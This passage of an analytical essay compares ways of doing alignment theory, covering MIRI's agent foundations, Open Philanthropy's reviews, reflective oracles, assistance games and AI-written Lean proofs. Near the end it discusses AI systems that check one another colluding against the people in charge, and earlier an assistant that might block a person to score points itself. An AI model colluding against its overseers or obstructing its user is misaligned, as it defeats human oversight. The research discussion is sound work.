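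But a group that had made no progress could give the same warning and be just as correct. If the warning is a reason to discount outside criticism, outside review can't support the research either, so a funder needs some other reason to believe in the work.

The reviews were more informative than this. Soares had written that he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws, but one of them found important problems in a main proof. He had given the paper on HOL only a 10% chance of a good reception, but its reviewer admired it. The reviewers surprised MIRI in both directions, which they could not have done if they had disliked everything unfamiliar.

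### Difficulty and relevance

The paper that impressed its outside reviewer, by Fallenstein and Kumar, was the one closest to an established field. It concerns HOL, a logic that proof-checking software uses, and had been published at a conference on such software. Fallenstein and Kumar had in mind a program that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is acceptable. By Gödel's theorems, a general logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so the program cannot just prove that its own reasoning is sound. Their software supports a tower of systems in which each can accept the proofs of the one below. The height of the tower depends on how strong an assumption the user makes about the existence of very large sets.

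The outside reviewer knew of no earlier implementation that could support such towers of any height in a general-purpose logic, and estimated that about 20 people in the world could start a project like this immediately. One of the two advisers rated the project's promise for safety as "fairly typical". The other thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" because advanced AI systems will probably not reason by proving theorems.

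If Open Philanthropy had relied on the outside reviewers alone, it would have encouraged MIRI to write more papers like this one. Its questionnaire asked them separately how difficult the results were and how significant they were for the theory of reasoning, but not how relevant they were to safety. Those questions are enough in a field that agrees on which problems matter. Alignment researchers do not agree on this, so it was important that the review had advisers judge relevance separately.

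Yudkowsky went further in an email that Soares attached to his comments. He thought that when a MIRI solution looks hard, MIRI is "flailing around" with complicated results because it does not yet understand the subject. His example of real progress was Armstrong's utility indifference. The original proposal failed completely, but people who know it understand that a safe off switch is an open problem. Yudkowsky has a point, but if hard proofs are a sign of confusion and easy ones may be a sign of insight, the difficulty of a proof cannot count in MIRI's favour. Reviewers need another test, such as whether the new concept solves a problem someone else had already stated.

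### Dewey's assessment and the 2017 grant

In his own assessment, published in 2017, Dewey agreed with MIRI that AIXI and similar theories are unsatisfying accounts of how an AI system should reason. But he put the chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help people build aligned systems at about 10%. He had found no case where a complete theory of ideal reasoning had helped engineers predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. He also thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

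Dewey counted the shortage of supporters among AI researchers as evidence against the work. He thought MIRI's unusual style and its distance from universities explained only part of the shortage, since most reviewers had described the papers' aims accurately and academics had taken up other topics that MIRI raised, such as corrigibility.

He also acknowledged a case that pointed the other way. Few professional philosophers supported MIRI's decision theory, but Dewey believed it was a significant step forward because a few philosophers who had studied it seriously said so. He did not extend this trust to the rest of MIRI's theory because he knew of no comparable readers who vouched for it. This is a sensible rule, but it depends heavily on who happens to have read the work. Even partway through his 100 hours of study, Dewey wrote a summary that revealed many misunderstandings, and Soares later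 blamed his own explanations for them.

Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom the field regarded as outstanding. It had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's research. It had also made several other grants in the area by then, so it worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI. It gave MIRI \$3.75 million over three years, which it expected to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget.

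Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical on balance, and it concluded only that there was now a more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. One enthusiastic review can reasonably support that conclusion, since a funder may back research that is unlikely to succeed if the possible benefit is large enough, but it is weak evidence that the research will probably succeed. Still, the change in Open Philanthropy's assessment shows that outsiders' views could shift once MIRI had a finished paper on a problem that others recognised.

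### Research that outsiders cannot see

In November 2018 MIRI announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), most results would remain internal unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the step useful, if only because others would see its consequences. A reader commenting on *On MIRI's New Research Directions* found it sensible because it would help the researchers focus.

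The policy made it much harder for outsiders to judge the work, because they cannot check a proof they are not allowed to read. When a proof is available, a specialist can check it even if the formalism seems strange, as the reviewers did in 2016. A secret result in an established formalism is just as uncheckable, though outsiders would at least have similar published work to compare it with. The policy did not cover everything, since Garrabrant published his theory of finite factored sets in 2021.

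In February 2019, three months after the announcement, Open Philanthropy recommended another \$2.65 million for MIRI over two years. It saw the arguments for and against the grant much as it had in its earlier write-ups. MIRI could evidently keep a major funder without regularly producing new papers for outsiders to review.

### New places for review

Alignment researchers have since tried to build their own substitutes for an established field's reviewers. When the Alignment Forum opened in 2018, its founders chose an online forum over a conference or journal because they expected faster and more thorough review. *An Alignment Journal: Features and Policies*, a plan for a new journal, says that a few papers on forums attract deep scrutiny, but most get no careful expert review, and universities give little credit for it. It also says that traditional journals often lack expertise in the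 alignment literature, and that machine learning conferences draw on a restricted pool of hurried reviewers.

The ILIAD conference series offered reviewers for its 2025 proceedings \$200 for a useful review and \$400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another \$100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", which describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely audience.

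Daniel Herrmann wrote about a paper by Abram Demski that uses a formalism based partly on finite factored sets. Demski studies updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it received its evidence, and asks when such an agent would not want to modify itself. Herrmann warned that the formalism is dense, that the theorems need strong assumptions, and that readers who hope for surprising mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic". He thought the paper's value lay in its definition of a fair decision problem, because decision theorists could compare their theories more easily if they agreed on one.

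He also pointed out that the formalism does not distinguish two agents who see different things from one agent who might have seen either. This suits updateless theories but not their rivals, so the formalism is a poor tool for deciding between them. A careful reader can evidently assess a new formalism in some depth, and can value its ideas even if the proofs are unsurprising.

The planned journal will also use reviewer abstracts and expects to pay reviewers roughly \$500 to \$2,000 a paper. According to *The Alignment Journal: Organization, Personnel and Scope*, its senior editors include both Hadfield-Menell and Kosoy, and Christiano is an adviser. It was inviting selected papers in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

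The journal's rules address several of the complaints from 2016. Proofs must be correct, but a paper need not be novel in the strict traditional sense, as long as it is the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now. The journal also welcomes attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the authors can explain, which would help fill the gap in the historical record of such failures.

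The value requirement will be the hardest to apply to new formalisms. As a commenter on *An Alignment Journal Coming Soon* pointed out, much foundational work is not itself about alignment, and researchers do it in the hope that it will eventually help. Editors who share that hope may be too generous, and a journal run by the field could approve whatever the field already likes. The organisers intend to recruit many reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, who should help catch errors and missed literature. But those reviewers will be no better able than the professors of 2016 to judge whether a correct theorem makes AI safer.

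## What each path has produced since 2016

Both the extended formalisms and the new ones have produced theorems. Reviewers can check the proofs without knowing whether the results will ever make an AI system safer. After ten years of work, one can also ask whether anyone has tested the formalisms in experiments, whether people other than their inventors use them, and whether they have changed deployed AI systems.

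### What a capable agent must know

Tom Everitt, who developed the theory of incentives with Carey, later worked on the older question of whether an agent that performs well must contain a model of its world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which Everitt co-wrote, points out that the well-known good regulator theorem of 1970 shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller acts deterministically. The theorem had seemed to show that such an agent must contain a model, but a controller that does the same thing in every situation also acts deterministically.

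In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Everitt proved a stronger result, that an agent that keeps doing well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. The 2025 theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals instead. The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward, in which the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals made up of steps, such as "reach the workshop, then find the engineer". For goals of up to $n$ steps, it must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent, where $n$ is the depth and $\delta$ is the failure rate.

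The proof shows how to extract a model by offering the agent choices. Suppose a lever opens a door with a probability unknown to the observer. The observer gives a robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left and then pull the lever 100 times with the door opening at most 30 times, or turn right and then pull it 100 times with the door opening more than 30 times. A competent robot chooses the option that is more likely to succeed. The observer repeats the offer with cut-offs other than 30. If the robot switches from right to left at a cut-off of about 40, the door opens about 40% of the time.

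Let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads to a given state, and $\hat{P}$ the observer's estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $P$ is 0.4 and the agent is as good as possible at goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate is off by at most 0.07. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the limit rises to about 0.1. But if $P$ is 0.001, the error can be as large as 0.0045, more than four times the true value. An agent can be very competent by this standard and still model rare events poorly, and these may include the accidents that matter most for safety.

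Agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing about the probabilities from such an agent's behaviour, even if the agent is optimal.

The theorem complements two older methods. Planning derives behaviour from a goal and a model of the world, and inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from behaviour and a model. Richens and colleagues derive the model from behaviour and goals.

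They also compare their result with the one from 2024. Coping with new environments takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a room's temperature and the reading on its thermometer always rise together. An agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other, until someone heats the thermometer with a lighter.

Several proposals for safe AI need an accurate world model to check a system's plans, and Richens and colleagues suggest extracting one from the system itself. Carey had already raised two doubts about using the 2024 theorem in a similar way: real systems do not cope with every possible change, so they may not have the full causal model, and what they know may be spread over millions of weights that nobody can read. The 2025 method avoids the second problem because it needs only the agent's behaviour. On the first, Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random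 environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents that failed completely at some goals. The theorem gave no guarantee for these agents, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

However, the experiment's random world has only 20 states, making it much simpler than a real one, and the theorem assumes that the agent sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings. The theorem and the experiment show that a world model can be extracted from an agent, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

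### The grain of truth

A theorem from the other path concerns what agents can know about each other. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeatedly play the same game. Each player starts with beliefs about the other's strategy, updates them by Bayes' rule, and plays the best response. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain much by changing strategy, if each player's initial beliefs give some probability to the other's actual strategy. They called this condition a *grain of truth*.

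The condition is hard to meet. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If each player believes that the other will cooperate until some round $t$, or until someone defects, and then defect forever, the best response is a strategy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. But if the players also consider tit for tat possible, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer among the strategies they consider. A player who uses it is then doing something the other considered impossible. A player usually has to be more complex than whatever it predicts, and two players cannot each be more complex than the other. Before 2016, researchers knew only small sets of strategies that avoided the problem, and had several proofs that certain desirable properties could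 not hold together.

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced the tool that solves it, the *reflective oracle*, in 2015. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs. Given a program $T$ that prints 0 or 1, and a number $p$, it answers whether $T$ prints 1 with probability greater than $p$. Programs may consult the oracle while they run, and may even ask it about themselves. For programs that always finish, the rule is

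$$O(T,p) = \begin{cases} \text{yes} & \text{if } \Pr(T=1) > p \\ \text{no} & \text{if } \Pr(T=1) < p \\ \text{either, possibly at random} & \text{if } \Pr(T=1) = p \end{cases}$$

The third line prevents a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will itself print 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite. If the oracle returns yes, the program prints 0, and if it returns no, the program prints 1, so either fixed answer is wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program prints 1 exactly half the time. The third line then applies and allows the random answer.

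A player with access to the oracle can use it to predict opponents who also have access, and to work out a best response. That best response is itself a program that consults the oracle, so the set of all such programs contains the best responses to beliefs about its own members, as the grain of truth requires. The set also contains every strategy an ordinary computer could carry out.

Leike and colleagues prove that a program can approach a reflective oracle, although no ordinary program can compute one. The program keeps revising its answers, and these eventually settle on the correct ones, but nobody can tell when they are close. The proof also covers players who do not know the rules of the game. Such players may never try a risky but informative move if they always choose what looks best. They can avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random according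 to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true. If every player does this, play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of MIRI's research problems by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, values reflective oracles because they let a theorist treat agents like any other part of the world, but says that models of rational agents built on them still have major limitations. Even so, alignment researchers had invented reflective oracles and used them to solve a problem that game theorists posed more than twenty years earlier, and specialists could recognise the answer by their own standards.

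### Who else uses the new formalisms

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google, uses the reflective oracle a decade after its invention. The paper aims to build a theory of learning agents that deal with other learning agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the environment follows fixed rules, which is false if the environment contains agents that are also learning. It also treats the agent as separate from its environment, as MIRI had long complained. The paper instead describes agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, so what such an agent learns about itself can change what it expects of others.

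The difference shows when an agent plays a single prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The standard analysis treats the copy's move as fixed, so defecting always yields 1 or 2 points more. An agent that predicts itself may think its copy has a 90% chance of making the same move it does. It then expects $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$ from cooperating and $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 1.4$ from defecting, so it cooperates. Philosophers disagree about whether this way of choosing, called evidential decision theory, is rational. Meulemans and colleagues argue that it is rational for agents that are part of the world they predict.

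The agents in Meulemans and colleagues' paper can predict one another consistently only if each has a grain of truth. To ensure this, Meulemans and colleagues draw on reflective oracles, which they call a "landmark mathematical construction", and build a related oracle of their own. They take the idea of embedded agency from Demski and Garrabrant. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, co-wrote this Google paper, so the users belong to a neighbouring tradition, but the idea has clearly spread beyond MIRI. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the 2016 result to any game whose rules a computer could follow.

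This use doesn't show that the formalism helps with alignment. Meulemans and colleagues mainly want agents that learn better alongside other agents, and their result is as likely to make AI more capable as to make it safer. Wei Dai had the same worry about work on decision theory.

Logical induction has spread less far. Demski later drew broader lessons from it about how beliefs should change. Outside MIRI, Levine presents it to mathematicians as a possible tool for AI agents that meet unfamiliar programs. Two programs can cooperate if each can prove that the other will, but an agent may have to act before it has found a proof. The agent could use a logical inductor's prices to adjust, in an exact way, its confidence that the other program will cooperate while it keeps searching. The algorithm is far too slow to run in its current form, so for now this is a suggestion about how to think.

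Finite factored sets have had the least time to spread. So far they have led to factored space models, which Garrabrant developed with new collaborators, and a paper by Demski, a long-time colleague, draws on them for part of its formalism.

### Carey's verdict on causal diagrams

Carey's 2024 thesis set goals for causal models of incentives, and Carey concludes that the models succeeded at making safety problems precise and showing how they relate. The best example is a 2022 paper in which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described a range of separate worries as incentives to control "delicate" things, such as a user's preferences or a system's training data. They then showed that several proposed remedies have the same form, in which the system's objective ignores some of the causal paths by which it could score well. Other researchers used the framework to define deception and to study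 when a system has an incentive to be unfair. Carey's acknowledgements name Farquhar as a collaborator, so not all of these researchers were outsiders.

Carey calls the application to real systems a partial success. Farquhar and colleagues reduced how much a recommender changed its users' preferences, but only in a toy model. Francis Ward and colleagues turned the instrumental control incentive into a test of behaviour and applied it to language models. Carey found only a handful of such practical follow-ups.

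The thesis gives several reasons. To stop a recommender from profiting by changing people's preferences, designers need to know how the system represents that effect, or how the preferences would have developed without interference. Most leading systems do not use causal models, and data about users is expensive. It is also hard to measure how strong an incentive is, because the definition compares what happened to a user with what would have happened to the same user after a different decision, and no experiment can show both.

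Carey, whose doctorate was on this theory, therefore advises researchers to start from a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing concepts and then looking for somewhere to apply them. For someone who wants AI systems to explain their decisions, for example, the theory can be used to identify which observations would change an optimal decision, but not how much each one matters or whether the system can give its reasons. This advice also qualifies the hope that a common language would let knowledge accumulate. The language helped researchers organise their ideas but had little effect on how anyone built systems.

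### An assistant that builds houses

Assistance games had little experimental support for most of the decade. Published examples involved around ten possible goals or fewer, in small grid worlds where a robot might collect lemons or gemstones. Laidlaw and colleagues, a Berkeley group that includes Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, built a much harder game in Minecraft. The assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. The grid measures 11 by 10 by 10 cells and allows more than $10^{400}$ possible plans. Both players gain a point when either one correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point when either makes a mistake.

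If the designer first fixes a model of how the person behaves, the assistant's problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process with one decision-maker. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, performed badly on this problem. An assistant that knows nothing about the building plan mostly puts blocks in the wrong place. Its score also depends on what the person does, so it is hard to tell which of its actions helped. The clearest pattern in this noisy feedback was that placing blocks lost points, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing.

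Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the person's plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each cell and predicts the person's next action. A search then uses these predictions to simulate continuations and pick the assistant's action.

The choice of human model also mattered. Theorists often assume that people act nearly optimally, but models built on that assumption predicted real players poorly and built houses much faster than the players did. Laidlaw and colleagues built a better model by recording five people playing, training a network to imitate them, and combining the network with some planning. This is the kind of step Hadfield-Menell had in mind when he proposed relaxing the unrealistic assumptions one at a time.

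In simulation, the modelled person needed 245 building actions when working alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built about a quarter of the house. With an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, the person still needed 241. Sixteen people then built houses with each kind of assistant and rated its helpfulness out of 5. On average, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When a player broke one block of a wall that was too high, it removed the other excess blocks.

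The imitator represented only the first stage of the usual training of AI assistants. The full method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), was hard to apply in this game, so Laidlaw and colleagues did not test it. The experiment also provides little evidence about control, since nobody tried to switch the assistant off. Rewarding the PPO assistant only for its own blocks made it slightly more useful, but they warned that this could be dangerous. An assistant with that reward may gain by stopping the person from building so that it can do the building itself. It gains nothing that way in an assistance game, because it shares a reward with the person.

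When Laidlaw and colleagues published in 2025, RLHF and its variants were the dominant way to train general AI assistants. These methods learn a reward from people's judgements of a model's answers, so, like inverse reinforcement learning, they infer what people want. Assistance games also encourage a model to remain unsure of its user's goal and act to find out, which RLHF does not. Laidlaw and colleagues propose applying assistance games to language models as future work. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would converse with it, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. A coding assistant could face tests that the user cannot see, which would give it a reason to look for bugs that the user has missed. This suggests that, by 2025, assistance games had not shaped how leading models were trained.

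### MIRI changes course

Much of MIRI's effort went into work other than new mathematics, although its history is often taken as a verdict on that approach. From 2017, it ran a second programme alongside agent foundations to find new foundations for optimisation, as an alternative to the gradient descent used in modern machine learning. In 2018, Nate Soares wrote that this work involved a lot of software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, and he thought it could absorb good engineers in a way that agent foundations could not. He also wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

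Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares reported that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. The work stopped partly because he thought it was too slow for the time left before very powerful AI. One MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, said that a research push from about this time had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing".

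Agent foundations lasted longer. MIRI named as its most interesting public work of 2020 infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a theory that does not take the boundary between an agent and its environment as given. But in June 2024 the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, left to continue as independent researchers. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly doubted that this type of work would yield significant results in time. MIRI was by then prioritizing policy and communication and calling for a halt to development of the most advanced AI. Late that year, a member of its communications team said on an online forum that it still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

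The 2017 programme is weak evidence about formalisms, because it aimed at a new way to build AI and MIRI kept most of its results private. The end of agent foundations at MIRI is more relevant. Soares and Yudkowsky had founded and sponsored the team, knew its unpublished work, and had good reason to want it to succeed. Their loss of hope is therefore serious evidence that the work was moving slowly, but not that the theorems were wrong or the questions confused. MIRI praised the team's work when the team left, and the same employee who said that the research push had produced almost nothing called agent foundations a "slam dunk" whose ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

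### How far the record can settle the choice

| | Extended formalisms | New formalisms |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems | Graphical tests for incentives; world models from behaviour | Logical induction; the grain of truth; infra-Bayesian regret bounds |
| Experiments | Minecraft assistant with 16 people; toy recommenders | An infra-Bayesian agent in small decision problems |
| Use beyond the inventors | Work on deception and unfairness, partly by collaborators | Google's theory of embedded agents; a survey for mathematicians |
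| Effect on deployed AI | None evident by 2025 | None evident |

The extended formalisms are clearly ahead on experiments. The gap in theorems and outside use is smaller than critics of MIRI might expect, and neither path has produced much for deployed systems. This table doesn't show differences in what each path had to work with.

Spending on the two paths is hard to compare. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, but most of its research that year was not public, and the public part was not typical of the whole. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the published formalisms cost or whether they were poor value for money. Spending on adapting existing formalisms is even harder to add up, because universities and companies pay many of the salaries. Open Philanthropy funded both paths. It gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, and it also funded Carey's doctorate and the Berkeley centre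 behind AssistanceZero.

Researchers extending established formalisms also had more help from other people's work. Laidlaw and colleagues could use a ready-made collection of Minecraft houses, AlphaZero's search and an existing method for modelling human players. A comparison of the two paths shouldn't correct for this help, because access to it is one of the main reasons to extend an established formalism, and the Minecraft experiment shows how useful it is. Differences in the number of researchers do need correcting for, since more people would produce more results with any mathematics.

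New theories may also need more time. Influence diagrams were more than forty years old when Everitt and Carey applied them to AI safety, whereas the oldest of the new formalisms in the table has had about ten years. Soares gives the more extreme example of Archimedes, who solved problems in what is now calculus some two thousand years before anyone made the subject easy to teach. But one could say the same in defense of any theory that nobody uses. A fairer early sign is whether people use a theory for a problem they already had, and of the new formalisms, only reflective oracles have clearly passed that test.

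Both records are also selective. MIRI announced the failure of its 2017 programme, which few organisations do, but has kept the details private. On the other path, most failures go unreported. PPO's failure to solve the Minecraft game was published because another algorithm succeeded, which made the failure a useful comparison. If no algorithm had worked, there might have been no paper. Comparing only successes will overrate whichever path has had more attempts.

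Theoretical research can also have influence beyond its theorems, through the later work of the people who did it. Jan Leike, who helped solve the grain-of-truth problem, later co-led the OpenAI team that set out to solve alignment in four years. Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of reflective oracles, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Their early theoretical work may have shaped how they approached those jobs, but no one can tell by how much, and both also did a lot of other kinds of work.

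Counting theorems leaves out the work of posing problems. Soares wrote in 2018 that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle". The shutdown problem supports this view, since researchers on both paths have built on the version that Soares and colleagues made precise in 2015. Posing it may have been MIRI's most useful contribution to the field, and MIRI did so in ordinary utility theory. Game theorists also posed the grain-of-truth problem in established terms, but solving it required a new mathematical object. In both cases, people who disagreed about which mathematics to use could still agree on what would count as an answer.

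## Whether short timelines and AI theorem proving change the choice

Researchers produced nearly all of the results since 2016 at the pace of human mathematics and hoped they would arrive in time to matter. Powerful AI may now arrive before a theory developed at that pace is ready, but AI systems can also prove theorems much faster than people can.

### The argument from time

If powerful AI is a few years away, a theory that takes decades to develop will arrive too late. This argument persuaded some of the people who had done most to start agent foundations. Yudkowsky, who in 2018 compared the missing theory to Newton's mechanics, later said that too little time remained for such work to have much effect. Open Philanthropy's advisers had made a similar point in 2016 about the case where transformative AI arrives within 20 years.

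Someone who expects powerful AI in three years has reason to doubt both extending existing formalisms and inventing new ones. The case against new formalisms is stronger, since borrowing a concept is usually quicker than inventing one. But the extended formalisms had not visibly changed any deployed system by 2025.

David Manheim, co-author of the 2022 survey of arguments for agent foundations, defended mathematical work in 2023. He noted that nobody knows how much time is left, and argued that a short deadline rules out theory only if policy also fails and a full technical solution is needed at once. He added that a short deadline probably makes every approach less likely to succeed. That is true, but it hurts slower approaches more. A five-year deadline would leave a project that needs twenty years almost no chance of success, but would barely affect one that needs two.

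Manheim's better argument separates the first general AI systems from the far more capable ones that may follow. Limited deployment and human oversight might keep the first kind under control for a decade or two. He doubts that the same methods would work on strongly superhuman systems, but if they hold until then, a theory that develops slowly could be ready when those systems arrive. He also thinks theory is useful before it is finished, because many experimental safety projects study problems that theorists described years earlier.

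Manheim was writing before AI could do research mathematics. When asked whether language models might speed up this kind of theory, he agreed they could, but he expected them to speed up AI capabilities work just as much, which he would consider a net loss.

### How fast machines now prove theorems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems and got results on 372 of them. About 63% of these were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs. Leech and colleagues judged at least three of the problems to be at the level of a Fields Medal. They put the computing cost very roughly at \$100 to \$1,000 per result. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports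 that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

For 42% of the results, OpenAI also supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. AI can also convert old proofs into Lean. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof filled roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that produced a complete Lean proof of 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The team found a flaw in a published argument for one component, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, takes a different route to avoid it.

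How much this weakens the argument from time depends on how much of a theorist's time goes into proofs. Suppose a theory would take $T$ years, a share $p$ of that time goes into proofs, and AI does proofs $s$ times faster. The theory then takes

$$T\left(1 - p + \frac{p}{s}\right)$$

years. With $T = 20$ and $s = 100$, a theory that is 80% proof work takes about four years, and one that is 20% proof work still takes sixteen.

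People can draw three conclusions from AI theorem proving about the choice of formalism. One is that established formalisms gain most, because AI models can use their literature and their libraries of checked proofs. Another is that new formalisms gain most, because someone with a good definition no longer needs a community to work out its consequences. The third is that neither gains much, because a lack of proofs was never what held alignment theory back.

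### What a large literature is worth to a machine

David Bessis, a mathematician who left the university to found a machine learning company, gives the best reason to expect established mathematics to benefit from AI. *The fall of the theorem economy* uses his term "Overhang" for the value that lies unused in existing papers because nobody has connected them. A professional mathematician has typically read a few hundred articles out of millions, whereas a model can train on all of them. Bessis once came up with a concept that felt completely original, then discovered that it was essentially equivalent to a construction in a distant branch of mathematics. A model might have detected the resemblance before he did.

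Alignment theory has benefited from connections to other fields. The 2016 simplification of assistance games relied on an idea from a control theory journal, and a model trained on both literatures could routinely propose such connections.

An AI prover also needs the definitions in a form it can use. In November, Axiom released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. People and AI agents can import its definitions and theorems directly into new proofs (Axiom, *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, 2026). Permanent tags link each item to the original text, which mathematicians already know, so readers can check that the Lean version matches its meaning.

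But a concept can be standard in textbooks and still be missing from Lean. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a forum post by an undergraduate, reported this problem soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model. It predicted that AI would write near-superhuman Lean proofs within months, and estimated that alignment theorists had two or three months to prepare. It recommended that they agree on formal definitions in every field they used, and that each researcher list 100 to 1,000 questions. It also recommended that they insist on machine-checked proofs, because the models of the time tended to hide or play down the gaps in informal ones.

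The author then spent a few weeks learning Lean and found that nobody had formalised most of the necessary objects, including Nash equilibria, probabilistic networks and computational complexity. The author explained that the list of questions didn't exist because "the language to ask the questions doesn't exist yet". A project to define these objects soon grew too large for one student. One reader agreed with the general advice but thought the window could stay open for several years.

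Nash equilibria date from 1950 and Lean is a recent language, so this gap reflects who had been writing Lean code more than which mathematics is mature. AI can now fill such gaps quickly, though not always in a form that others can build on. Bessis describes an AI-written proof, about 200,000 lines long, of Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres. The volunteers who maintain Lean's main library did not welcome it, because it lacked the general definitions they wanted for use in later proofs. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly would probably cause "lasting damage".

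New formalisms can also draw on old literature, because their inventors mostly build them from existing concepts. The infra-Bayesian update rule turned out to be equivalent to one that two economists had published in 1993. A model that spots such matches early could save an inventor years, and the older theorems would then apply to the new formalism. Established formalisms still have an advantage here, but it is smaller over any new formalism that someone can translate into familiar terms.

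### A new formalism with machine support

Proof-based cooperation between programs is the best available test of whether AI can replace a community of researchers. In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games between programs that read each other's code. Ten years later, Christiano, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and three others introduced programs that act on what they can prove about each other. Few people worked on the subject, and the proofs are easy to get wrong because they refer to themselves.

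One such program is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, it searches for a proof, at most $k$ symbols long, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. In 2022 Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell listed the outcome of DupocBot playing against CupodBot as an open problem.

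Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solved it for a specific system of logic. Their argument is short:

1. The logic treats "cooperate" and "defect" as two interchangeable labels. Swapping them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
2. Swapping the labels in DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and the other way round. Whatever DupocBot does to CupodBot, CupodBot must therefore do the opposite to DupocBot.
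3. One of them cooperates, then, and the other defects. DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates, because it does so only when it has proved that its opponent will cooperate too, and the logic proves only true statements.
4. DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the value of $k$.

This matters for alignment because some safety methods rely on AI systems to check one another, and those checks fail if the systems cooperate against the people in charge. Duclaux and colleagues extended the theory to programs that have only partial information about each other, and in their simulations more transparency generally led to more cooperation. A designer who fears collusion may therefore want to limit what the systems can learn about one another.

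Duclaux and colleagues wrote the definitions and theorem statements. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models then wrote most of the Lean code, about 159,000 lines in roughly two months. Either people or an AI proof agent wrote the proofs of what happens when particular programs meet. These proofs settle 34 of the 36 possible pairings of the study's eight central programs, counting each program against itself.

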